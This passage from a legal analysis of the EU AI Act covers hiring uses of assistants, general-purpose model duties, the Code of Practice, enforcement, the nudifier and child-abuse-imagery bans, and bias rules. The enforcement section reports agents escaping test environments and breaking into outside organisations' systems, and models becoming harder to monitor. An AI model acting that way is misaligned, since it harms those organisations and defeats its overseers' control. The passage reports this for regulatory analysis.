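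Paragraph 12 would also affect who has the duties. Point (c) covers only systems that have not been classified as high-risk. If the assistant's provider advertises it for choosing applicants, the assistant is high-risk from the start, and an employer that uses it as advertised remains a deployer. The table applies both rules to the employer's options.

| What the assistant's provider does | What the employer does | Who has the provider's duties? |
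|---|---|---|
| Consistently excludes hiring | Builds a CV-ranking tool on the assistant | The employer |
| Consistently excludes hiring | Makes ranking applicants in the chat window its standard practice | Probably the employer |
| Consistently excludes hiring | Summarises CVs in the chat window | Unclear; possibly nobody |
| Advertises the assistant for choosing applicants | Ranks applicants in the chat window | The assistant's provider |

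A recruiter could therefore type the same prompt into two equally capable assistants and create duties for a different company each time. This is odd from the applicants' point of view, but it puts the burden on whoever chose the high-risk use.

The case is harder if the assistant's provider wrongly considers its product not high-risk. Read literally, point (c) could then make the employer a provider, because nobody has classified the assistant as high-risk. A court might instead ask how the provider should have classified it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may answer this.

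### Changing filters and changing models

A company can also become a provider by substantially modifying a system that is already high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. According to CERRE, changes to input and output filters, guardrails and safety thresholds can alter a system's risk. An employer that switched off a filter in a purchased hiring tool might therefore become its provider, if the filter was needed for compliance and the vendor had not planned for customers to switch it off.

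Other common changes are harder to judge. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. Extending the tool to promotions and adding attendance records and video analysis would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings, or if the vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer version. The new model may make different errors even though the product's name, purpose and risk class are unchanged.

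In these cases, an authority can at least compare the modified tool with the version its provider originally assessed. CERRE points out that a general assistant that has never been high-risk has no such assessment, so the authority has no fixed starting point from which to measure a change of purpose.

Agents add a further difficulty, because a high-risk use may arise without anyone choosing it. An employer who asks a general office agent to fill a vacancy has given it a hiring task. But if a manager asks the agent only to clear an overflowing inbox, it might compare the job applications it finds there and reject half of them. CERRE considers point (c) poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from someone's decision. Paragraph 12 might still make the agent's provider responsible if the provider had advertised it for all office work. If the provider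 had consistently excluded hiring, it is hard to say who would be responsible under these rules.

### Should the duties follow the use or the model?

While lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, Helberger and Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that generative AI does not fit a scheme of use-based classes. Its makers do not build it for a particular context, and it is so easy to use that people can adopt it on a very large scale, so a provider can hardly predict the risks in advance. They proposed a separate "general-risk" category for such systems. They also pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to regularly look for systemic risks and reduce them.

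Hacker, Engel and Mauer reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). They argued that the law should focus on specific high-risk applications rather than on the pre-trained model. A versatile model has so many possible uses that its developer could not realistically assess and manage all the risks, and only the largest companies could afford to try. A software firm that builds a hiring tool knows much more about how employers will use it than the model's developer does. They still supported some minimum standards for all large generative models and cooperation between the companies in the supply chain.

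Others, including the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, held that some risks arise in the model whatever its use. If a model company trains on documents that demean a group of people, every application built on the model may inherit the problem, and the firms that build those applications cannot inspect or change the data. In its 2023 policy brief, *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*, the institute argued that fixes in the application could not deal with such risks effectively. It also opposed letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The Commission took a position close to this in paragraph 12 three years later.

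The final Act combines parts of all three proposals. It keeps use-based classes for systems, as Hacker and his co-authors wanted, and regulates models separately, as the AI Now Institute wanted. Its duties for models with systemic risk resemble the platform rules that Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested, although the duties depend mainly on a model's capability.

The objection that use-based classes do not fit language models is strongest for general assistants and agents. When a firm builds a product for hiring or exam marking, it has chosen a use, so the classes work much as they would for any other software, even though the underlying model may have many other uses.

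The argument for concentrating on applications also depends on someone downstream being able to take on the duties. A software firm with a hiring product can test it and document the results. An HR department that uses a standard prompt also has an application, but it may have no engineers and no access to the model. Requiring it to act as a provider might mainly lead it to stop using the prompt or buy a proper tool. That would be good for applicants, but it would happen only if the department knew about the rule.

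Those who want to regulate a model regardless of its use have to show that its faults carry over into applications. This is plausible for an ability such as writing malicious code, which is available to anyone who can get past the safeguards. It is less certain for bias, because instructions, fine-tuning and the way people use an answer can all change who is treated worse. Whether bias carries over is an empirical question that lawmakers could not settle by choosing where to place the legal duties.

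One can also divide the duties between the companies. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes companies that train a model from those that fine-tune it, integrate it into products or deploy it, and builds on principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. In the hiring example, dividing the duties by control would make the model company responsible for the training data, the software firm for the prompt and the scoring, and the employer for what happens to the people at the bottom of the list. Foreseeability divides the duties less clearly, since a model company can easily foresee that some customers will rank applicants without knowing which customers will.

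Hacker and his co-authors preferred to regulate applications, but they accepted that rules against discrimination might apply directly to model developers. This makes practical sense because only the model company controls the original training data. But lawmakers put the Act's duty to examine training data for bias among the requirements for high-risk systems, so it falls on the provider of such a system, for example a hiring tool.

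## What must the maker of a language model do, and does that include filtering?

The Act requires most providers of general-purpose AI models to describe how they filtered their training data, but it does not require all of them to filter it. Providers of the most capable models must also reduce systemic risks, and filtering is one way to do that. The Act's chapter on models does not require every provider to remove hateful or prejudiced text from the data, or to check prompts and answers while the model is running. The closest thing to a universal filtering duty concerns copyright.

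Article 53 contains the duties for general-purpose models in general, and Article 55 adds more for models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Which providers | What it means for filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | All, except for open-source models without systemic risk | Describe any filtering of training data and any methods for detecting bias |
| Information for downstream providers (Article 53, Annex XII) | The same | Describe the curation of the data |
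| Public summary of training content (Article 53) | All | Describe in general terms any measures against illegal content |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | All | Leave out works whose owners have opted out |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risk (Article 55) | Only for models with systemic risk | Filter if other measures would leave the risk too high |

### What providers have to write down

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes no numerical threshold, so the Commission proposed one in guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as a multiplication) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Under the same guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original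 training. The software firm with the hiring tool would rarely use that much, so these duties stay with the model company.

Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider has to give the type and origin of its training data, explain how it obtained and selected the data, and describe its curation methods (the annex's examples are cleaning and filtering). Where applicable, it must also describe how it detects unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request this file, but the public cannot.

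Suppose one company runs a classifier over its data and removes the 5% of documents that score highest for abusive language, while a competitor trains on everything it has collected. Both satisfy Annex XI if they report accurately what they did. The annex sets no threshold for the classifier, does not limit the bias that may remain, and does not require a company to correct a bias it detects. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, includes a form for this documentation. A provider can answer on the form that it had no methods against bias.

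Annex XII is a shorter list of what the model company must tell downstream providers. It entitles the software firm to learn the type and origin of the data and how the company curated it, but does not mention methods for detecting bias. The firm has a better argument under Article 53 itself, which requires information good enough for downstream providers to understand the model's limitations and meet their own obligations. A firm that must examine its hiring tool for discrimination could reasonably argue that this includes any relevant bias the model company already knows about. If the company refuses, the firm can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel for alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

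Open-source models are partly exempt. A provider that publishes the weights and the main technical information under a free licence does not have to prepare either kind of documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The makers of a small open model may therefore never have to tell anyone whether they filtered out abusive text, although users can test the model themselves.

### What the public can find out

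Every provider, open-source or not, must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The AI Office's six-page template for the summary mostly covers the sources of the data, such as public datasets, scraped websites, user data and text generated by other models. In the final part, the provider describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and what it did to keep out or remove illegal content. A general description is enough, and the provider need not reveal trade secrets.

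Readers would learn little about bias even from a complete answer to that last question. Child sexual abuse material and some incitement to hatred are illegal, but most text that could teach a model to underrate women or foreigners is lawful. A 1950s careers guide that recommends nursing to girls and engineering to boys would pass any filter for illegal content.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries of training content published up to January 2026. They used search engines and AI search tools, and manually checked model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summary from any of them. They then used an index of open-source AI to find more providers, and ended up with four summaries. They also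 found a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but was not presented as the required summary.

They graded these five documents on 242 points. For each point, one evaluator judged the information sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and a second evaluator checked the result. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. On the part of the form that includes illegal content, the four labelled summaries all scored at least 92% for transparency, compared with 52% for Phi-4.

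These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, so a company with a poor filter would score well if it described the filter clearly. The evaluators chose the weights for the 242 points themselves and had not yet tested them with the summaries' intended users. The absence of summaries from the six large companies is probably the more important finding, since much smaller organisations had produced good ones. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary was not always a breach. But Blankvoort and colleagues point out that many of the large providers had released updated models since August 2025.

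By late August 2026, many companies had still published only cursory information or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Copyright as a filter

EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved the right, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. Article 53 requires every provider to have a policy for identifying and respecting such reservations. In practice, the provider must keep certain documents out of its training data, regardless of the model's purpose or level of risk. This is a filter in the broad sense, although it selects documents by their owners' wishes rather than their content.

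Providers who sign the Code's copyright chapter agree that their web crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner sets out what crawlers may collect. The crawlers also may not get around paywalls, and they must skip websites that courts or authorities in Europe have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. Signatories also promise proportionate technical safeguards against answers that unlawfully reproduce training text. An output filter that compares answers with protected works would be one such safeguard, as would training the model not to recite long passages.

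The copyright rules could affect bias by changing whose writing the model learns from, though that is not their aim. If most newspapers opt out and most discussion forums do not, forums will make up a larger share of the data. The rules do not require the company to test for this effect.

### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. A provider whose model reaches this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users.

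A common rule of thumb gives the computation as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below the threshold. With 150 billion weights and the same data it would need 1.35 × 10²⁵ and exceed it. Bias has no place in this calculation. The smaller model might well be the more prejudiced of the two, and its provider would still have only the duties in Article 53.

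For models above the threshold, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not mention filters, but the duty to mitigate requires the provider to act on a risk, not just describe it.

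### How a provider decides whether to filter

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, turn Article 55 into a procedure. Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the chapter must:

1. identify the systemic risks the model could create, and write scenarios for each
2. analyse each risk by testing the model and gathering other evidence, and estimate its probability and severity
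3. decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable
4. if not, add safeguards and go back to the first step.

The company sets its own criteria for the third step, but it has to describe and justify them in a document it gives the AI Office. For the most serious risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. One tier might be the ability to guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. The company must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may underestimate the model's abilities and users may find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it has reduced that risk, and it must restrict the model or withdraw it from the market where necessary.

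Filters are part of the fourth step, where the chapter gives eight examples of safeguards, beginning with "filtering and cleaning training data" and "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs". Others include refusal training and giving access only to vetted users at first. These are only examples, so a company can choose other measures, but whatever it chooses must be appropriate to the risk and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it. The chapter illustrates data filtering with text that might teach a model to give a false account of its own reasoning, not with abusive or prejudiced text.

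Suppose two companies find that their models have reached the virus tier. One runs its model only on its own servers and may not need to filter its training data. It adds refusal training and an output filter, hires outside experts to try to get past them, and releases the model after the experts fail. The other company wants to publish its model's weights, which would let users remove both safeguards. It probably has to remove the dangerous material from the training data, find some other protection that survives retraining, or keep the weights private.

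The Code recognizes that filtering can have drawbacks. It favors methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precision takes more work. It also invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess, so a company cannot wait for proof of harm before acting.

Signatories must document their safeguards in much more detail than Annex XI requires of ordinary providers. Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report that describes every safety measure, why it is adequate and where it falls short. It also lists the topics on which the company intends the model to refuse instructions. The company keeps a detailed description of the safeguards for at least ten years. It publishes at most a summary, with sensitive details removed, and only if doing so helps assess or reduce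 systemic risks.

The company that wants to sell the model also decides how much risk is acceptable, which is an obvious weakness. This resembles the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe for the risk classes. Outside evaluators and the AI Office provide some check, though the AI Office depends heavily on what companies report.

### What happened to discrimination

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The second draft, from December, kept it on that list, but the third, from March 2025, moved it to a separate list of risks that companies might consider.

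In the final Code, every signatory must assess four "specified" systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The Code still mentions discrimination. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, and the Code includes non-discrimination among the examples they "will draw upon" when they list possible risks. It also names "discriminatory bias" as a tendency of models that may give rise to systemic risk. Signatories therefore have to consider discrimination, but they may conclude that the risk is not systemic and take no further steps.

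Several politicians who had negotiated the Act, including the MEP Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission in March 2025 that the third draft wrongly made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, made a similar objection. They had a good argument from the text of the Act, because its definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on fundamental rights, and Recital 110 includes harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international work on these models has identified.

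The case for the drafters' choice rests on another part of the same definition, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The final Code treats this as an essential condition. A model needs unusual capability to help design a virus, but not to give lower scores to CVs with foreign names, and much simpler programs have discriminated in hiring. On this view, discrimination is a real harm that belongs under the rules for high-risk systems and ordinary equality law.

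That argument holds for many biases but not all. Employers are more willing to hand a whole recruitment process to a more capable model, and if thousands of them use the same one, an applicant it underrates may get the same judgement from all of them. The model's capability could therefore help the bias spread widely, even though it didn't cause it. A company could reasonably classify the bias as a systemic risk, and the Code would then require the company to reduce it to an acceptable level.

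Even then, the company might need to rebalance its data or change later training rather than add a content filter. If the company decides that discrimination is not systemic, neither the Code nor Article 55 requires it to do anything further about bias, and its remaining duty is to document its detection methods.

The European Commission may take a broader view of risk than the Code, which lists four specified risks. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when enforcement began, named "threats to fundamental rights" alongside those four as dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. A news item does not change the law, but the Commission will probably question a provider that ruled out discrimination as a risk without a proper analysis.

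### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for model providers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier stressed in September (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

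The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. For a model company's own chat assistant, one authority can therefore examine the training data, the refusal training and the output filter together. A national authority generally still supervises the software firm's hiring tool, while the AI Office supervises the model inside it. If something in the model makes the tool discriminate, the two authorities will have to cooperate to establish that.

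Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Blankvoort and colleagues also count Meta as a signatory, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show the AI Office by other means that they comply. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

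Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered protection against theft of the models, access for outside evaluators and how companies monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published a training summary.

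Later requests followed incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

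The AI Office may struggle to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Brussels group The Future Society, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others signed an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and called for the capacity to verify them.

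Virkkunen and the Commission have not named bias as a subject of these requests. Of the subjects they have named, monitoring of use comes closest to filtering, because a company that checks prompts and answers for misuse can also block them. The Commission has so far dealt with one prominent failure of output safeguards under the Digital Services Act instead of the AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission used that law when it opened a formal investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images from its Grok tool.

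## Which bans oblige a provider to install safeguards such as filters?

Two bans that began to apply on 2 December 2026 come closer to requiring content filters than any other part of the AI Act. Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic sexual imagery of real people without their consent, and Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a general image generator or chat assistant in the EU if users can readily make such material with it and it lacks adequate safeguards. The company can choose which safeguards to use. The older bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities contain no such condition, although the European Commission expects safeguards there too.

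### From Grok to a ban

Nudifiers, websites and apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones, had been spreading for years before the EU banned them. According to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026), X's chatbot Grok drew far more attention to the problem early in 2026, when its users made sexual images of real people, including children. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) puts the number in the thousands.

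Members of the European Parliament proposed a ban, and lawmakers added it to the Digital Omnibus, the package they were already negotiating to simplify the Act. The Council adopted its position on 13 March and the Parliament on 26 March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, a statement by digital-rights groups, called the harms "real and severe" but objected to putting new bans in a simplification package when the Act already has a procedure for reviewing its bans.

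The new rules apply to the tool itself, so the provider of a generator has to stop users from making such images, whereas a platform can delete them after someone posts them. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban because the Digital Services Act mainly deals with how the images spread on platforms.

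### When a provider breaks the bans

Point (ba) covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activities. The ban does not apply if the person has explicitly consented to that particular use of AI. Point (bb) applies regardless of consent and takes its definitions from a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. It also covers wholly synthetic material that shows no real child.

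Article 5(1a) then limits when a provider breaks either ban. It amounts to three questions:

1. Is making this material the system's intended purpose? If so, the provider may not sell the system.
2. If not, is the material still a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or capabilities, without significant technical modification? If it isn't, the bans do not apply to the provider.
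3. If it is, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that people observe or report? If it doesn't, the provider may not sell the system.

The Act does not define "reproducible". An image that nobody can obtain again would presumably not count, but a prompt that works only occasionally probably would, because users can repeat it. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

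Article 5(1a) requires technical safety measures against sexual deepfakes, so excluding them in the terms of service is not enough. Suppose two companies build assistants on the same image-capable model and advertise both for office work. The first company blocks requests to undress people and checks every finished image. The second does neither, and its users can easily make nude pictures of their colleagues. The first assistant is probably legal and the second is banned, even though they share a model and an intended purpose. By contrast, a provider can usually stay out of the high-risk class for hiring or exam marking by consistently excluding those uses.

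The bans apply to systems in every risk class. If a shop's customer-service chatbot runs on a model that can also edit photographs, the firm that sells the chatbot needs safeguards for photo editing. It could rely on the model company's filters if they are good enough, or switch off image output.

A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected generator for lawful pictures does not breach Article 5, even if the generator produces a nude by accident. Someone at home who makes a fake nude of a classmate is not a deployer, but criminal law may apply.

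### What counts as an adequate safeguard?

Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus lists measures that safeguards "could include". These include filtering steps such as data cleaning and refusal training, as well as abuse detection and a channel for reporting material. Neither the recital nor Article 5 mandates any single technique, so a provider could comply without a training-data filter if its other measures worked well enough. AlgorithmWatch had wanted the law to require protection both in the underlying model and at the prompt.

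Under the recital, measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. The state of the art changes, so a filter that was good enough in 2026 may not be in 2028. Because the effect must be demonstrable, a provider needs evidence such as test results, and showing that competitors use the same filter is not enough.

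The two conditions may conflict. OpenAI and Google already block prompts that ask for nude pictures of people, but Köver reports that users can get around these blocks. If even the best available filters fail against well-known tricks, a provider that copies them might meet the first condition but not the second. It might then have to remove a function, such as editing photographs of real people.

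No filter will stop every attempt. A filter that stops 99.9% of a million attempts still lets 1,000 through. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann therefore argued that the law should not ban systems whose safeguards users can bypass only with considerable effort. The final text partly accommodates this, since a sufficient reduction is enough under the recital. But Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, and a recital cannot override an article. The limit on "significant technical modification" also does not excuse a filter that fails against clever wording, because rephrasing a prompt is not a technical modification.

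Providers also have to correct misuse after release. If people on a forum share a phrase that defeats the filter, a company that runs the assistant on its own servers can block the phrase, suspend accounts and test for similar phrases. A company that learned of the phrase and did nothing could break the ban even if its filter had been adequate at release.

Collecting evidence is difficult for child sexual abuse material because a successful attempt to generate it produces an illegal image. Point (bb) makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which according to Recital 13 includes legitimate testing of whether a system complies. Whether a company can safely run such tests therefore depends partly on the country. Where the law is unclear, a company could test indirectly, for example by checking whether the model can produce realistic nudity at all.

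### Consent and the nudifier sites

A filter can recognise nudity in an image but not whether the person depicted consented to the image. For systems intended to make intimate images of real people, Recital 12 calls for a way to reliably collect the depicted person's consent and demonstrate it afterwards.

Most of the large nudifier sites seem to fall well short of this. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They mainly ask uploaders to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph has consented. In a test of ten sites with a lifelike AI-generated picture, none rejected it because of its content, and six displayed a nude version for free.

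This test suggests that the sites do little to check who is in a photograph. It does not prove that they broke the ban, because point (ba) protects only identifiable people and the person in the picture did not exist. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need to see how the sites process images, or test them with real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office's powers also cover systems embedded in very large online platforms, such as Grok within X. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework to enforce the ban. On the ban's first day, the European Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudifier apps on their services.

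Small companies face a lower maximum fine. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower of the Act's two maximum fines applies to them, so a nudifier site with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most 7% of that, or €140,000. Its owner would probably worry more about an order to leave the market.

### Freedom of expression

Nude pictures are often lawful, and people make them for art, medicine and satire as well as pornography. AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but warned that it must not cover images of invented people or images made with consent. It also wanted art and satire to be exempt from the duty to obtain consent.

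The lawmakers accept in Recital 14 that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but consider the interference justified because the bans protect other people's rights and are "closely tailored". The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and only changes that make an image more revealing or more explicit, so brightening an existing nude photograph is allowed. Providers of systems with other purposes need only take reasonable and adequate measures.

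The ban has no general exception for satire. It does not cover a cartoon of a naked prime minister, but it would cover a lifelike image, even one that showed the prime minister riding a dragon, because the test is whether the person looks real, however unrealistic the scene. This seems defensible, since a realistic fake can humiliate someone even if it is meant as a joke.

Recital 14 is less convincing about what companies will do in practice. A provider risks a very large fine if its filter lets too much through, but the Act sets no penalty for blocking lawful pictures. Since the filter cannot detect consent, the cheapest solution for a general assistant is to refuse nearly all realistic nudity, even though the bans do not require it to refuse images such as a medical illustration that shows no identifiable person.

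### Models that anyone can download

Users who download a model can run it without its input and output filters. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann feared that making developers liable for every later misuse would damage open-source AI. They proposed making anyone who removes the safeguards responsible for the resulting system. Köver reads the final rules as assigning responsibility this way.

The text supports that reading if removing the safeguards takes a significant technical modification. Retraining a model on thousands of pornographic images would probably qualify, but deleting the line of code that switches on an output filter probably would not, so a developer who relied on such a filter could still be responsible. The bans therefore give developers of downloadable image models a reason to build safeguards into the weights, above all by filtering sexual images out of the training data.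 That filtering would also make the model worse at depicting lawful nudity for every user.

The duty to correct misuse is lighter for these releases because it depends on how the provider distributed the system. A developer cannot recall copies from thousands of private computers, but it could publish a safer version and warn the websites that host the old one.

A company that publishes only weights might also argue that the bans do not apply to it, because Article 5 covers systems, not models. On that argument, the provider would be whoever adds an interface to the model. Recital 12's reference to open-source releases shows that lawmakers expected the bans to apply to some of them, but it does not settle whether the bans apply to weights published alone.

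### Do the new bans apply to text?

A chatbot that writes a sexual story about a real person probably does not break point (ba). Text is not on its list, and "similar material" most naturally means other things that people see or hear. Recital 12 describes realism in terms of a person's face, voice or body. Article 50's rule on marking AI-generated content expressly includes text, which suggests that lawmakers would have listed text in point (ba) if they had meant to cover it. The directive behind point (bb) likewise deals mainly with visual depictions and live performances. The Commission's draft guidelines on the two bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, may clarify this.

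Many chat assistants also produce pictures or speech, and the bans cover those functions. An assistant that imitates a real person's voice in a sexual recording could fall under point (ba) even if it produces no image. According to Köver, the ban applies only to the part of a general system that generates the prohibited material, so a provider could withdraw its image function and keep selling the text assistant.

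The language model still matters for compliance, because in many assistants it reads the request and writes the instructions for the image generator. Refusal training or a text filter can stop the request at that point, and an image classifier can catch what they miss. Agents are a harder case, because an agent with no image generator of its own may be able to download and run one when a user asks. It is unclear whether the resulting images are a foreseeable outcome of the agent's "capabilities".

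### Manipulation and exploitation

For a model that produces only text, two older bans are more relevant. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Both bans apply to systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that is not their objective, so a provider can break them without wanting to harm anyone.

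The Commission published guidelines on the older bans in February 2025. They are not binding, but *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, predicts that they will persuade authorities and courts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that general-purpose systems may also fall under these bans. Under the guidelines, providers of such systems should build in effective safeguards against reasonably foreseeable harmful behaviour and misuse, as far as this is feasible and proportionate. They should also exclude prohibited uses in their contracts.

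This expectation resembles Article 5(1a) but has a different legal role. For a general system, missing safeguards are part of the definition of the offence under the new bans. To establish a breach of the older bans, an authority has to show a prohibited technique or exploitation, a distortion of behaviour and likely significant harm. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), there must also be a plausible causal link between them. A provider with no safeguards has not broken the older bans if its chatbot does not manipulate or exploit anyone.

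A conventional output filter would also help less. Suppose a companion chatbot for teenagers discourages a lonely user from seeing friends, then offers more of its company for money. A filter that checks one answer at a time might let each message through because it appears affectionate and harmless. The provider would need to examine whole conversations and know something about the user's age and situation, since the same sales pitch may be harmless to a confident adult. Changing the chatbot's training might work better, for instance by no longer rewarding it for keeping users online.

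## What must a high-risk system built on a language model do about bias?

The provider of a high-risk system must look for bias, take appropriate measures against the biases it finds, and document how it did both. The Act does not prescribe a technique or set a limit on how much bias may remain. Removing data is one possible measure, but it is not required and may not be enough. For hiring and the other Annex III uses, these rules apply from 2 December 2027. They are hardest to follow for a firm like the one with the hiring tool, which builds on a language model whose training data it has never seen.

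### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers training data, the data developers use to tune a model and choose between versions (validation data), and the data they use to check the result (testing data). The amended text is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The provider must manage these data in ways that suit the system's intended purpose. Paragraph 2 lists eight things this includes, four of which matter most for bias:

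- stating the assumptions about what the data measure (point d)
- examining the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination (point f)
- taking "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases (point g)
- identifying gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to address them (point h)

Assumptions matter in hiring because nobody can directly observe which applicant was best. If the software firm checks its tool against past hiring decisions, it assumes the recruiters chose well. If the recruiters favoured men, a tool that copied their decisions would look accurate.

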